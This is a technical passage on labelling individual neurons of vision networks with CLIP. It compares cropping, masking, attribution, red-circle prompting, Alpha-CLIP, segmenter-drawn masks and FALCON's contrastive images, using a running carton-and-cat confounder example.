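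$$\sigma_B^2 = W_b\,W_f\,(\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

This favours a division into two groups with very different means, as long as neither group is tiny. Suppose the carton neuron's map has 4 values of 10 over the carton, 8 values of 4 around it, where a cat is lying, and 37 values of 0. A threshold between 4 and 10 gives $\sigma_B^2 \approx 6.47$, and one between 0 and 4 gives about 6.66. The lower threshold is chosen because its value is larger, so the foreground includes the cat. If the values around the carton were 3 instead of 4, the higher threshold would give 6.72 and the lower one 5.26, and the foreground would shrink to the four strongest positions. A small difference in activation can therefore determine whether the crop includes the cat.

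In the second step, software traces the outline of each active area and puts a rectangle around it. The third step cuts the largest of these rectangles out of the photograph, skipping any that overlap too much with earlier ones. An image with two separate cartons can therefore yield two small crops instead of one big crop that includes the room between them.

The method ranks the crops together with the original photographs to select the neuron's top images. If cropping removes something the neuron's activation depends on, the crop will activate the neuron weakly and may drop out of the ranking.

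The ranking also favours crops for a less useful reason. Describe-and-Dissect ranks images by mean activation, which is only about 0.82 for the photograph of a small carton, whose activation map has four values of 10. In a close crop, the carton fills the frame, so the mean is 10 if the neuron still outputs 10 wherever there is cardboard. A crop can therefore outrank the photograph it came from even though the neuron's peak activation is the same.

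Bai and colleagues keep the whole photographs because crops alone can mislead. One layer 3 neuron is active on such small areas that the captioning model tends to make up irrelevant content when given only the crops. Two whole photographs among the neuron's top images make it much clearer that the neuron is related to dogs. Bai and colleagues also criticize an earlier method, FALCON, for relying on crops, because it tends to miss concepts that take up a whole scene.

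The evidence that the crops help is thin. The *Describe-and-Dissect* project page gives only one example, neuron 475 in layer 3, whose list loses irrelevant candidates when the crops are added to the probing set. One chosen example can't show how often this happens, or whether the crops ever remove a correct candidate. People rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels highly, but those ratings don't isolate the effect of the crops, because the method also writes its own candidates and tests them on generated images.

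### How far a neuron can see

Masking and cropping by activation both rely on the assumption that the cause of a high value in the activation map lies close to the corresponding position in the image, which can be false in a deep network.

Each convolutional layer computes a value from a small window of the previous layer's output, and each value in that window came from a window in the layer before. The receptive field, the patch of the photograph that can affect a value, therefore grows from layer to layer. If a layer's filters are $k$ positions wide, and neighbouring positions in its input correspond to points $j$ pixels apart in the photograph, the width of the receptive field grows from $r$ to

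$$r' = r + (k-1)\,j$$

ResNet-50 starts with a filter 7 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time, so $r = 7$ and $j = 2$. A pooling step with a window of 3 increases $r$ to $7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ and doubles $j$ to 4. Layer 1 has three blocks, each with one filter of width 3 that adds $2 \times 4 = 8$ pixels, bringing $r$ to 35. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table for PyTorch's version of ResNet-50.

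| End of layer | Size of activation map | Spacing in pixels | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 by 56 | 4 | 35 |
| 2 | 28 by 28 | 8 | 91 |
| 3 | 14 by 14 | 16 | 267 |
| 4 | 7 by 7 | 32 | 427 |

By layer 4 the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel-wide photograph, so each of the 49 values can depend on almost any pixel. The map is a reasonable guide because pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence, since more paths through the layers lead from them to the value. But a high value over the carton could still depend on a cat at the far side of the room.

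If a neuron's activation also depends on what surrounds the active region, a mask would hide part of the cause. This would happen with the scene neuron that is active on grass only near animals. Widening the mask by half a receptive field would avoid the problem. This is practical in layer 1, where it adds about 17 pixels on each side, but in layer 4 it would add more than 200 and bring back nearly the whole photograph.

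In early layers a mask can also be too tight. A neuron that detects the boundary between two colours may be active only along a thin strip, and a mask of that strip might leave too little of either colour for CLIP to recognise the boundary. In a related case, Srinivas and colleagues describe two neurons, labelled "checkerboard" and "spirals", whose activation patterns differ from what a person might use to identify those shapes.

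If the masked photograph still activates the neuron strongly, the visible region is enough to produce that response. A drop in activation is harder to interpret, because the mask could have hidden something the neuron responds to, or the blank area could have disturbed the network.

### Attribution as a guide to the region

Attribution methods are meant to directly identify which parts of the photograph made a neuron active, whereas the activation map shows only where the neuron is active. These methods start from an output, such as the neuron's activation, and work backwards through the layers to estimate how much each pixel contributed.

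Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, trace each neuron's activation back to the photograph with an attribution method called Concept Relevance Propagation. They then crop the photograph to exclude content whose attribution is less than 1% of the highest value.

A 1% threshold is low enough that the crop is unlikely to remove a real cause, but it also lets in more background. If the highest attribution is 5, on the front of the carton, anything at or above 0.05 counts as relevant. A cat's tail on the other side of the picture, with an attribution of 0.06, would stretch the rectangle to include the tail and everything between it and the carton.

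SemanticLens then averages the crops' embeddings and picks the closest text. If the similarity is below a set threshold, the neuron gets no label.

Dreyer and colleagues say the averaging smooths out background noise, and report that the average has converged by 30 crops in their ImageNet experiments. As in the linear model, though, averaging can't remove a cat that is in every crop.

Concept Relevance Propagation wasn't available for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues use enlarged activation maps for those models instead. But the most active position can be further from the cause in transformers than in other models. For Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature, a crop based on the activation map could cut out the spilled pills that caused the activation.

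Attribution can also explain the wrong output. In 2025, Sannomiya and Hotta, in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, added attention-based crops to WWW, a CLIP-based labelling method that crops the centre of every photograph. Grad-CAM, the technique they use to place the crops, highlights the parts of an image that support a particular class. For a class with score $y$, it combines the activation maps $A_k$ of a convolutional layer, usually the last:

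$$L = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the average gradient of $y$ with respect to the values in $A_k$, so a channel gets a larger weight if raising its activation would raise the class score. Sannomiya and Hotta centre the crop on the highest value of $L$. They run the crops through the network and, for each neuron, choose the 40 that activate it most.

They crop each photograph before choosing a neuron, so every neuron gets the same crop. This works for a final-layer neuron on photographs of its own class, because Grad-CAM then highlights what the neuron responds to. It could fail badly for the carton neuron, because if the network classifies a photograph as "tabby cat", Grad-CAM will probably peak on the cat, and the crop will centre on the confounder.

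Sannomiya and Hotta tested final-layer neurons of ResNet-50, where this problem rarely arises. Their results are still useful because they measured the effect of the crop separately from that of their other change, which was to replace cosine similarity with t-vMF similarity, a function that narrows the spread of scores. Their candidates were about 80,000 entries from WordNet, an English dictionary database.

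| Method | Closeness to class name (CLIP) | Closeness to class name (mpnet) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 88.76 | 70.05 | 42.62 |
| WWW with t-vMF | 88.89 | 70.45 | 42.42 |
| WWW with Grad-CAM crop | 89.43 | 72.42 | 45.83 |
| WWW with both | 89.49 | 72.58 | 45.77 |

Mpnet is a sentence-embedding model, and the F1 score combines the share of chosen labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the method finds. Nearly all of the gain comes from the crop, which raises the mpnet score by 2.37 points and the F1 score by 3.21, while t-vMF adds little to the mpnet score and slightly lowers the F1 score.

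The gain depends on the candidate list. With WordNet, the share of chosen labels that match the class name rises from 66.2% to 69.8% for the full method. It stays at 95.5% with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and at 9.3% with Broden's names. A better crop seems to help most when the list contains both the right name and many close alternatives.

WWW already crops the photographs, so the experiment shows only the benefit of moving the crop to the region the network relies on. It doesn't compare cropping with showing CLIP the whole photograph.

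WWW can return several labels for one neuron, but it may still drop "carton" when "cat" scores only slightly higher. It subtracts the score of a bare template such as "a photo of a" from every candidate's score, then keeps the candidates that reach 95% of the best remaining score. If "cat" scores 0.30, "carton" 0.29 and the template 0.20, the remainders are 0.10 and 0.09. The threshold is 0.095, so WWW keeps only "cat". Without the subtraction, the threshold would be 0.285 and WWW would keep both.

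### The cat beside the carton and the cat inside it

When the cat lies on the floor beside the carton, masking works well, and it doesn't have to work on every photograph. In the linear model of the embeddings, each photograph of a cat with a carton has the embedding $0.6\,\mathbf{c} + 0.8\,\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the carton direction and $\mathbf{f}$ the cat direction. Suppose every top-activating image contains a cat, and the mask removes it completely from a share $q$ of them, leaving the embedding $\mathbf{c}$. The other images stay as they were. The average then scores

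$$\text{carton: } 0.6 + 0.4q \qquad\qquad \text{cat: } 0.8\,(1-q)$$

"Carton" wins when $q$ exceeds one sixth. With 30 top images, this happens if the mask removes the cat from at least six of them. The model leaves out any effect of the blank pixels on CLIP, which could shift both scores.

When the cat sits in the carton, the mask keeps both visible, and $q$ is zero. Blanking out the rest of the room may get rid of other wrong labels, such as "carpet", but it doesn't help "carton" outscore "cat". It may even make "cat" more likely to win. If the neuron responds most strongly to the open top of a carton, the active region is where the cat is, and the mask may hide most of the cardboard while leaving the cat fully visible.

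Raising the threshold doesn't reliably separate the cat from the cardboard. A tighter mask might leave only a bare cardboard corner, a flat brown patch that CLIP could label "wood" or "wall". Using attribution instead of activation could help if the attribution is fine enough to tell fur from cardboard, but a rectangular crop around the cardboard would still include the cat in the middle.

A finer activation map would be more useful. ResNet-50 has one in layer 1, with neighbouring values only 4 pixels apart, but a layer 1 neuron responds to patches just 35 pixels wide, so it is unlikely to detect cartons.

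## How CLIP reads masked images, and methods that avoid masking

Even a mask that keeps only the carton gives CLIP an unusual picture, because few of the web images it was trained on show an object on a black background. If CLIP handles such pictures badly, masking may replace one kind of wrong label with another.

### Blank areas, outlines and lost surroundings

When CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, it turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* that a completely blank patch becomes a "zero token", which natural images don't produce. The encoder still combines these zero tokens with the tokens from the visible region. If a mask keeps 16 of 196 patches, about 92% of the tokens carry no information about the object.

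The mask's edge is also part of the image that CLIP receives. When the edge follows an object closely, its shape can identify the object even if the surface is hard to recognise. The edge can also reveal an object that the mask was meant to hide. For example, if a precise mask hides a cat but keeps the carton it sits in, it leaves a black, cat-shaped hole that CLIP might match to "black cat". Masks from a 7 by 7 activation map are too coarse to trace an outline this way.

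A small visible region can also be ambiguous. A dark disc might be a wheel, a plate or a camera lens, and a person would decide by looking at what surrounds it. A mask removes that context along with the confounders.

### Perfect masks and perfect classification

Liang and colleagues measured CLIP's difficulty with masked images while working on open-vocabulary segmentation, which means dividing a photograph into regions and naming each one from any list of words. In many systems, a segmentation model first proposes unnamed regions, and CLIP then names each one from a crop with the background blanked out. Either stage can fail, so the researchers tested what happens when one stage is perfect.

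The experiment used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with 150 categories in which people have outlined everything in each scene. The score was the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each category, averaged over the categories. Ordinary CLIP scored 20.1% when it classified human-drawn masks. A second test used imperfect masks from a segmentation model and gave each one the name of the true object it overlapped most. The score rose to 66.5%, so naming the regions was a much bigger problem than finding them.

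Masking can't account for all of that gap, because CLIP also makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, and some category names overlap so much that a reasonable answer counts as an error. When Liang and colleagues gave CLIP the same rectangular crops with the background left in, the score fell from 20.1% to 13.8%. They suggest that the extra background makes it harder to tell which object to name. This is some evidence for using masks rather than plain crops to label neurons. But the masks in this test followed true outlines, and many regions in a scene are things like walls and roads, whose bounding rectangles include a lot of other objects.

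To adapt CLIP, they first built a training set of masked regions paired with words. They extracted the nouns from image captions and used CLIP to match each noun to a region in the picture, which produced 440,000 pairs with about 12,000 different nouns. They retrained the image encoder on these pairs. They also tried a lighter change that leaves CLIP's own weights alone and replaces only the zero tokens. If $T$ holds the tokens of the masked image, $M_p$ is 1 for patches with any visible pixels and 0 for blank ones, and $P$ holds trainable tokens, the transformer receives

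$$T \otimes M_p + P \otimes (1 - M_p)$$

where $\otimes$ denotes element-wise multiplication. The table shows the scores on the same 150 categories, now with masks from a segmentation model, whose own predictions the system combines with CLIP's.

| Change to CLIP | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Add 50 trainable tokens, keep the zero tokens | 25.5% |
| Replace the zero tokens with trainable ones | 26.5% |
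| Retrain the image encoder | 28.8% |
| Retrain, then replace the zero tokens | 29.6% |

Adding trainable tokens while keeping the zero tokens (second row) gives most of the gain seen in the third row, which weakens the case that blank patches cause the damage. Much of the improvement may come from training CLIP on this kind of task, with only a point or so due to removing the blanks.

Retraining also has a drawback for neuron labelling, where the candidate list may contain 20,000 words. When Liang and colleagues retrained CLIP on human-drawn masks with only 171 class names, its score on a harder test with 847 categories dropped from 7.3% to 5.3%. Retraining with nouns from captions instead raised the score to 8.8%. A retrained CLIP could therefore be biased towards words from its new training set, and a neuron might get one of those words for that reason. Liang and colleagues tested the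 model on segmentation, not on neurons.

La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (November 2025) relies mainly on end-to-end segmenters rather than two-stage systems. These segmenters use the vision-language model earlier, and find and name the regions together. La Rosa and Gilpin chose them partly because they adapt more easily to different levels of detail, such as whole objects or their parts.

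### Drawing a red circle

Another way to avoid blank areas is to leave the photograph intact and mark the region. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that drawing a thin red circle on an image makes CLIP's scores depend more on what is inside the circle. They compared circles with crops on bird photographs in which people had marked and named body parts. CLIP had to match a part's name to one of the marked locations in one test, and a location to one of the names in the other. Random guessing gives 8.2% accuracy in both tests.

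| Task | Crop | Red circle | Crop, one-to-one | Red circle, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the location for a name | 15.8% | 46.5% | 25.5% | 58.2% |
| Find the name for a location | 18.7% | 29.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% |

The last two columns use the fact that each name belongs to exactly one location, so a name assigned to one location is ruled out for the others. This one-to-one rule doesn't hold for neurons, since several can share a label and most candidate labels fit none of them. The closest match to neuron labelling is therefore the second row without the rule, where the circle leads the crop by about 11 points instead of 31.

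The difference probably arises because the circle leaves the rest of the image visible. When CLIP chooses a location for the name "beak", every option shows the same bird and differs only in where the circle is. When it chooses a name for one location, a name that suits the whole photograph has an advantage wherever the circle is. The name "cat" would have the same advantage if a cat appeared in every top-activating image.

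Comparing scores across different positions of the circle could reduce it. Suppose "cat" scores 0.31 with the circle on the cat and 0.29 with the circle on the carton, while "carton" scores 0.24 and 0.28. "Cat" scores higher even when the carton is circled. But moving the circle from the cat to the carton raises the score for "carton" by 0.04 and lowers the score for "cat" by 0.02, so choosing the word with the largest rise would give "carton". This only works if the circle can surround one object without the other, so a cat curled up inside the carton would still be a problem.

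The effect also depends on model size. On the second task with the one-to-one rule, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 22.1%, while OpenAI's largest vision transformer scored 56.5%. Shtedritski and colleagues link this to how rare such markings are in the training data. They used a classifier to rank six million images from a collection that CLIP was partly trained on, checked the top 10,000 by hand, and found 70 with drawn markings. They argue that only a large model trained on a very large dataset can learn from so few examples.

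CLIP also learns associations from those examples. News outlets circle missing people and suspects, and a circle makes CLIP more likely to describe a person as a criminal. On cropped photographs of people, the largest model chose a label such as "thief" or "suspicious person" 29.8% of the time without a circle and 47.9% with one. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 23.9% and 56.0%. A neuron that responds to faces could get the label "suspect" because of the marker, and with a long candidate list, "red" or "circle" might also score well. Scoring the same photographs with the circle elsewhere would help expose such labels.

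### Local concept scores in SALF-CBM

Shtedritski and colleagues tested the circle on body parts and on finding objects from descriptions. Benou and Riklin-Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, bring it closer to neuron labelling with SALF-CBM, a method that adds a layer of neurons with chosen meanings to an existing network. It draws a circle with a radius of 32 pixels at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, one at a time, and scores each of the 49 marked copies against a list of concepts. The result extends CLIP-Dissect's matrix with two coordinates for position:

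$$P_{n,m,h,w} = \frac{I(x_n^{(h,w)}) \cdot T(t_m)}{\|I(x_n^{(h,w)})\|\,\|T(t_m)\|}$$

Here $x_n^{(h,w)}$ is image $n$ with the circle at row $h$ and column $w$. The method then trains a new layer whose neurons each produce a 7 by 7 map that follows the scores for one concept. A final layer predicts the image's class from the averages of those maps.

SALF-CBM does the reverse of labelling, since it starts with a word and trains a neuron to match it. The same scores could also label an existing neuron. ResNet-50's last block also produces 7 by 7 maps, so a method could compare a neuron's 49 values per image with a candidate label's 49 scores, and keep the location information that CLIP-Dissect averages away. This would take 49 passes through CLIP per image instead of one, or about 5.5 million for a probing set of 113,000 images.

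The evidence that the local scores are accurate is indirect. With the same kind of final layer, SALF-CBM classified 75.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.0% for the earlier label-free method that uses whole-image scores. But high accuracy doesn't require each neuron to match its word. A more relevant test compared the maps for object classes with human-drawn outlines. SALF-CBM had an average IoU of 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best of six attribution methods. Some of that precision must come from the original network, because the new layer computes each map from features that already have a location. Benou and Riklin-Raviv also used ViT-B/16, and the circle had only a weak effect on how that model named bird parts.

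### Marking the region with an extra channel

*Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth channel to an image's red, green and blue channels, with 1 marking the region of interest and 0 marking everything else. CLIP then receives the whole photograph, unaltered, along with the location of that region.

The network needs only a small change, a new filter that reads the extra channel alongside the one that reads the colours. The new filter's weights start at zero, so at first the channel has no effect and the model behaves exactly like CLIP. Sun and colleagues then train the image encoder on millions of regions with matching text, and leave the text encoder fixed. They use existing models to outline and caption the regions, since nobody had written that many region descriptions. A tenth of the training samples are ordinary image-text pairs with the whole channel set to 1, which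 helps the model keep its ability to recognise full photographs.

They tested it on ImageNet photographs from 919 classes, where each photograph has an outline of the main object. The comparison includes a version of MaskCLIP that they modified for the task. MaskCLIP uses CLIP's internal features for each part of the image and needs no retraining.

| Method | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
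|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, whole photograph | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Mask-adapted CLIP, background blanked out | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Red circle | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| MaskCLIP, modified | 67.9% | 77.0% |
| Alpha-CLIP | 68.9% | 77.4% |

Mask-adapted CLIP does worse here than ordinary CLIP given no information about the region. Sun and colleagues say its training generalises poorly beyond segmentation. The photographs may matter as much, because in ImageNet the object is usually the main subject and its surroundings often suggest the right answer, whereas in ADE20K a rectangular crop may contain several objects, any of which CLIP might name. Hiding the background should therefore help on ADE20K and hurt on ImageNet, and a neuron's top-activating images can include both kinds of photograph.

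Alpha-CLIP leads ordinary CLIP by about four points on the larger model. MaskCLIP gets nearly all of that gain without training, so reading CLIP's features at the right positions may be enough for some purposes. Alpha-CLIP also doesn't need an exact outline. Marking a rectangle around the object gave 75.6% accuracy, which is more than half of the improvement an exact outline gives. This is encouraging for activation maps, which mark only rough regions, although a rectangle around the whole object is still a better guide than a region that covers half of it.

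Sun and colleagues use Alpha-CLIP for classification, captioning and image generation, among other tasks, but not for neuron labelling. Their accuracy test also doesn't measure how often the model chooses the name of an object outside the marked region, which is what matters most for the carton neuron. The cat beside the carton is still in Alpha-CLIP's input, and only the model's training makes it less likely to choose "cat". One could test this on photographs with two equally prominent objects by marking each in turn and checking whether the chosen word changes.

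### When the active patch is the wrong patch

Masks, circles and extra channels all need to know where the relevant content is. Activation maps are a less reliable guide to this in vision transformers than in convolutional networks, because any patch can draw on any other from the first layer onwards. Leaving aside some details, an attention step gives patch $i$ a weighted average of values from all the patches:

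$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the patch over the carton has the value 10 and the other 195 have 0. If a patch over the wall puts 80% of its attention on the carton patch, its output is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. If the carton patch spreads its attention evenly, its output is $10/196 \approx 0.05$. A neuron that takes this output as its input is far more active over the wall. Transformers also add each patch's earlier values back in, which tends to keep information in place but doesn't guarantee that the peak stays over the carton. Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature is an example of this displacement.

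Some patches are also very active for reasons that have little to do with their content. Large vision transformers tend to produce a few patch tokens with unusually large values, often in plain areas such as sky or wall, and seem to use them to store information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these outliers to a small set of neurons. They called them register neurons, after an earlier remedy that trained the model with extra tokens called registers. Moving the large activations of these neurons to an extra token that doesn't belong to any patch removed most of the outliers from the image patches without retraining the model.

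If a register neuron peaks on a patch of blank wall, a labelling method that masks the rest of the image would show CLIP only that patch, and might label the neuron "wall" even though the wall isn't what activates it. One warning sign is that many unrelated neurons in the same layer peak at the same patch. A better check is to cover the patch. If the neuron stays just as active, perhaps at another plain patch, the content of the first patch wasn't the cause.

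CLIP's own encoder is often a vision transformer, so the same problem affects methods that read its features at particular positions. A feature from the patch over the wall may partly describe the carton.

### Masks drawn from words

Network Dissection never had to show CLIP a masked image, but it could only use concepts that people had outlined. La Rosa and Gilpin remove that restriction by having a segmentation model draw the masks. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the model assigns one of them to every pixel of the unmasked photograph. The main version uses CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that builds on CLIP.

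The rest of the procedure follows earlier work on compositional explanations. It enlarges the neuron's activation maps and sorts their values into five ranges with a standard clustering algorithm. For each range, it looks for the concept or combination of concepts whose mask has the highest IoU with the pixels in that range. Combinations join up to three concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT. Trying them all would take too long, so the search keeps the five best labels at each step and tries to extend them.

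Suppose a neuron's highest range covers 300 pixels in total, 180 of them on cartons and 90 on suitcases. The carton masks contain 400 pixels and the suitcase masks 150. The scores are

$$\text{carton: } \frac{180}{300+400-180} \approx 0.35 \qquad \text{suitcase: } \frac{90}{300+150-90} = 0.25$$

$$\text{carton OR suitcase: } \frac{270}{300+550-270} \approx 0.47$$

The combination scores highest, and it records that the neuron responds to two kinds of object, which a single word would hide.

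Joining two concepts from the same list with AND, as in "carton AND cat", always selects nothing, because the segmenter gives each pixel only one concept per list. Users can supply several lists, such as one of objects and one of colours, which the segmenter handles separately. "Carton AND brown" then selects the brown parts of cartons.

This method has an advantage when the cat sits in the carton, because it also counts images in which the neuron is inactive. Suppose that in each of ten photographs the active region covers 100 pixels, half on the carton and half on the cat, and that the masks contain 100 carton pixels and 60 cat pixels. "Cat" scores $50/110 \approx 0.45$ and "carton" only $50/150 \approx 0.33$, so the method chooses the confounder. Adding ten photographs of cats without cartons, each with 60 cat pixels and no activation, lowers the score for "cat" to $500/1{,}700 \approx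 0.29$. The score for "carton" stays the same, so the method now chooses "carton". A method that uses only the top-activating images would leave out the added photographs.

### Comparison with human-drawn masks

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the approach on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probing set. They ran the same search with masks from three sources: people, a segmenter with a fixed vocabulary, and CAT-Seg given the concept names those people used. The last column gives the share of concepts that appear both in the labels from CAT-Seg's masks and in those from human masks.

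| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, fixed vocabulary | IoU, CAT-Seg | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that explanations are not noticeably worse when a model generates the masks. The IoU figures are weak evidence for this, because each method computes them with its own masks. If CAT-Seg labelled every carton as a suitcase, a neuron's IoU for "suitcase" would be the same as its IoU for "carton" with correct masks.

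The last column is more informative, but it is less reassuring because agreement is lowest in the highest activation range, the one closest to what other methods call top activations. The high agreement in the lowest range doesn't mean much, since the search often falls back on default labels there.

They also labelled 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, for which they treated human-drawn masks as unavailable. The human-mask method therefore had to use ADE20K photographs, and it produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". The fixed-vocabulary segmenter used the bird photographs, but its labels were mostly general words such as "bird". Its average IoU in the highest range was 0.029, compared with 0.077 for CAT-Seg, which was given lists of species, colours and body parts. Both methods used the same photographs, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing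 either with the ADE20K scores.

A survey showed 100 people active regions and asked them to rate how many of a label's concepts appeared in them, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Three people's responses were excluded. On the scene network, the human-mask and CAT-Seg labels both averaged 3.53. On the bird network, CAT-Seg's labels averaged 3.32, while the fixed-vocabulary segmenter's averaged 3.83, probably because the word "bird" was true of every picture. CAT-Seg's labels scored much higher for relevance to the task (4.30 against 2.59), but relevance measures whether a concept helps to tell birds apart, so "blue wing" would score well even for a neuron that responds to beaks. The survey also used different neurons for each method, which could explain some of the differences.

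### Errors from the segmenter

Some disagreements with the human-mask labels come from mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin say these are easy to spot by looking at the images. More often, the two labels are closely related, as when one method chose "CD player" and the other "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object.

They sorted the mismatched concepts by how often they occurred in the same images, and used WordNet to find pairs that a more general word could cover. They attribute mismatches in 12% of all concepts to differences in the level of detail. A further 17% involved concepts that appeared together in more than half of the relevant images, and 19% involved concepts that appeared together less often or not at all. The mismatches in the first group may not all be harmless. The group includes "mountain" and "hill", which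 are near-synonyms, but also "traffic light" and "road", which are different things that often appear in the same photograph. Masking should prevent errors like labelling a neuron "road" when it responds to traffic lights.

The segmenter also introduces errors because it must assign a concept to every pixel. If the list has no word for cartons, the segmenter labels their pixels as something else, perhaps "cabinet", which distorts the "cabinet" score for every neuron. Results on Pascal VOC, which has only 20 categories, fit this explanation. For 50 neurons, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.077 with human masks and 0.051 with CAT-Seg, compared with 0.098 and 0.103 on ADE20K, which has 847 categories. Adding "background" or "other" to the list can absorb some of the leftover pixels, but how well this works depends on the segmenter's training.

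Users can also add missing words after looking at the results. One neuron was labelled "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093, but its images seemed to show shops or shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't include as concepts. When La Rosa and Gilpin added them, they appeared in the new label and the IoU rose. The search still selects the words in the label, so a bad suggestion shouldn't end up there. But users can only suggest what they notice, and someone who thinks the carton neuron detects cats may never add "carton". Each addition also requires redrawing the masks for that list, which can change the pixels assigned to other concepts.

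The list can't grow indefinitely, because the segmenter computes a score for every concept at every pixel. For 10,000 words and an image of 640 by 640 pixels, that is about 4.1 billion scores, or 16 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. CLIP needs only one score per word for the same image. The segmenters are also weaker on patterns and other abstract properties, because most of them were trained with prompts like "a photo of a {}", which suit objects better than stripes.

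The choice of segmenter mattered more for the bird network than for the scene network. La Rosa and Gilpin tried five segmenters and describe the results as comparable. The average IoU in the highest range varied from 0.064 to 0.082 on the scene network and from 0.042 to 0.077 on the bird network, where the best segmenter scored almost twice as high as the worst on the same neurons and photographs.

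## Comparing active images with similar inactive ones

Suppose a neuron is active on a photograph of a cat and a carton. If it is inactive on a photograph of the same cat without the carton, "cat" is the wrong label. This comparison works even when the cat is sitting in the carton, where a mask would keep both visible, and it doesn't require knowing where in the image the neuron is active.

The inactive image has to resemble the active one to narrow down the label. A photograph of a bridge doesn't activate the carton neuron, but this only rules out "bridge", which was never a plausible label. Images that resemble a top-activating image but activate the neuron weakly are called contrastive images, and Gu and colleagues' guessing experiment suggested that they help.

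### FALCON

In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON, which describes a neuron with several words and removes any that also describe similar images that do not activate the neuron. They mostly studied the final layer of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without class labels.

FALCON starts with the images on which the neuron's activation exceeds a high threshold. It crops each image to the region the neuron responds to, which it finds by applying Grad-CAM to the neuron's activation rather than to a class score. It then uses CLIP to compare each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and keeps the five best matches. Finally, it extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions and drops uninformative words such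 as "photo" and "background".

Each remaining word $w$ gets a score. Let $C^w_{k,p}$ be the CLIP score of caption $p$ for crop $k$ if the caption contains the word, and 0 if it doesn't. With $K$ crops, the score is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_p\, C^w_{k,p}$$

Suppose the carton neuron has three crops. Captions with "cat" score 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 on them, so "cat" averages 0.31. Captions with "carton" score 0.30 and 0.27 on the first two. No caption of the third contains the word, so that crop counts as 0 and "carton" averages 0.19. FALCON keeps both words because they score above its threshold of about 0.08, and "cat" ranks first. It then runs the same extraction on the inactive images. If these also yield "cat", FALCON deletes the word, and "carton" ranks first instead.

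One of the paper's examples is a neuron that responds to komondors, dogs with long corded coats. The two highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). The inactive images also showed white dogs, so FALCON deleted both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

Each word is either kept or deleted entirely. Suppose a quarter of the inactive images show a cat near a shoebox, and their captions give "box" a CLIP score of 0.32. The average across all inactive images is 0.08, so if the same threshold applies to them, a few more images with shoeboxes would be enough to delete "box" from the carton neuron's description. Bouanani and colleagues make a similar criticism, that removing a partly relevant word can make the description less accurate.

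### How FALCON chooses the inactive images

FALCON looks for images that the network under study represents in nearly the same way as the active ones, apart from the neuron in question. It scales each image's final-layer representation to length 1. Let $h_i(x)$ be neuron $i$'s value for image $x$, let $h_{-i}(x)$ be the values of all the other neurons, and let $\bar{h}_{-i}$ be the average of those other values over the active images. The inactive set is

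$$L_i = \{x : h_i(x) < \epsilon_i \ \text{ and }\ h_{-i}(x) \cdot \bar{h}_{-i} \ge 0.7\}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the neuron's mean value over the probing set.

Some later papers omit the similarity condition when they describe this step. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) says that FALCON collects "the least activating images", and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* also mentions only low activations. Bouanani and colleagues include the condition. It is essential because the carton neuron's least activating images could show bridges or soup, and deleting the words for those would not remove "cat".

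The condition can also be impossible to meet. No image's dot product with $\bar{h}_{-i}$ can exceed the length of $\bar{h}_{-i}$, and the square of that length is the average dot product over all pairs of active images. If this average is below 0.49, no image can reach 0.7. A neuron with very varied active images therefore has no inactive images to compare them with. One of Kalibhat and colleagues' examples has no inactive images, though they don't explain why.

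Searching in the network's own representation has another drawback. Suppose a network that sorts parcels barely represents cats. Its representations of a doorstep with a cat and the same doorstep without one would be similar, so the inactive images might contain no cats. CLIP would still identify cats in the active images, and FALCON would then keep the word "cat" in the neuron's label. For FALCON to remove a confounder this way, the network must represent it in other features, even though it doesn't activate the neuron.

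### From single neurons to groups

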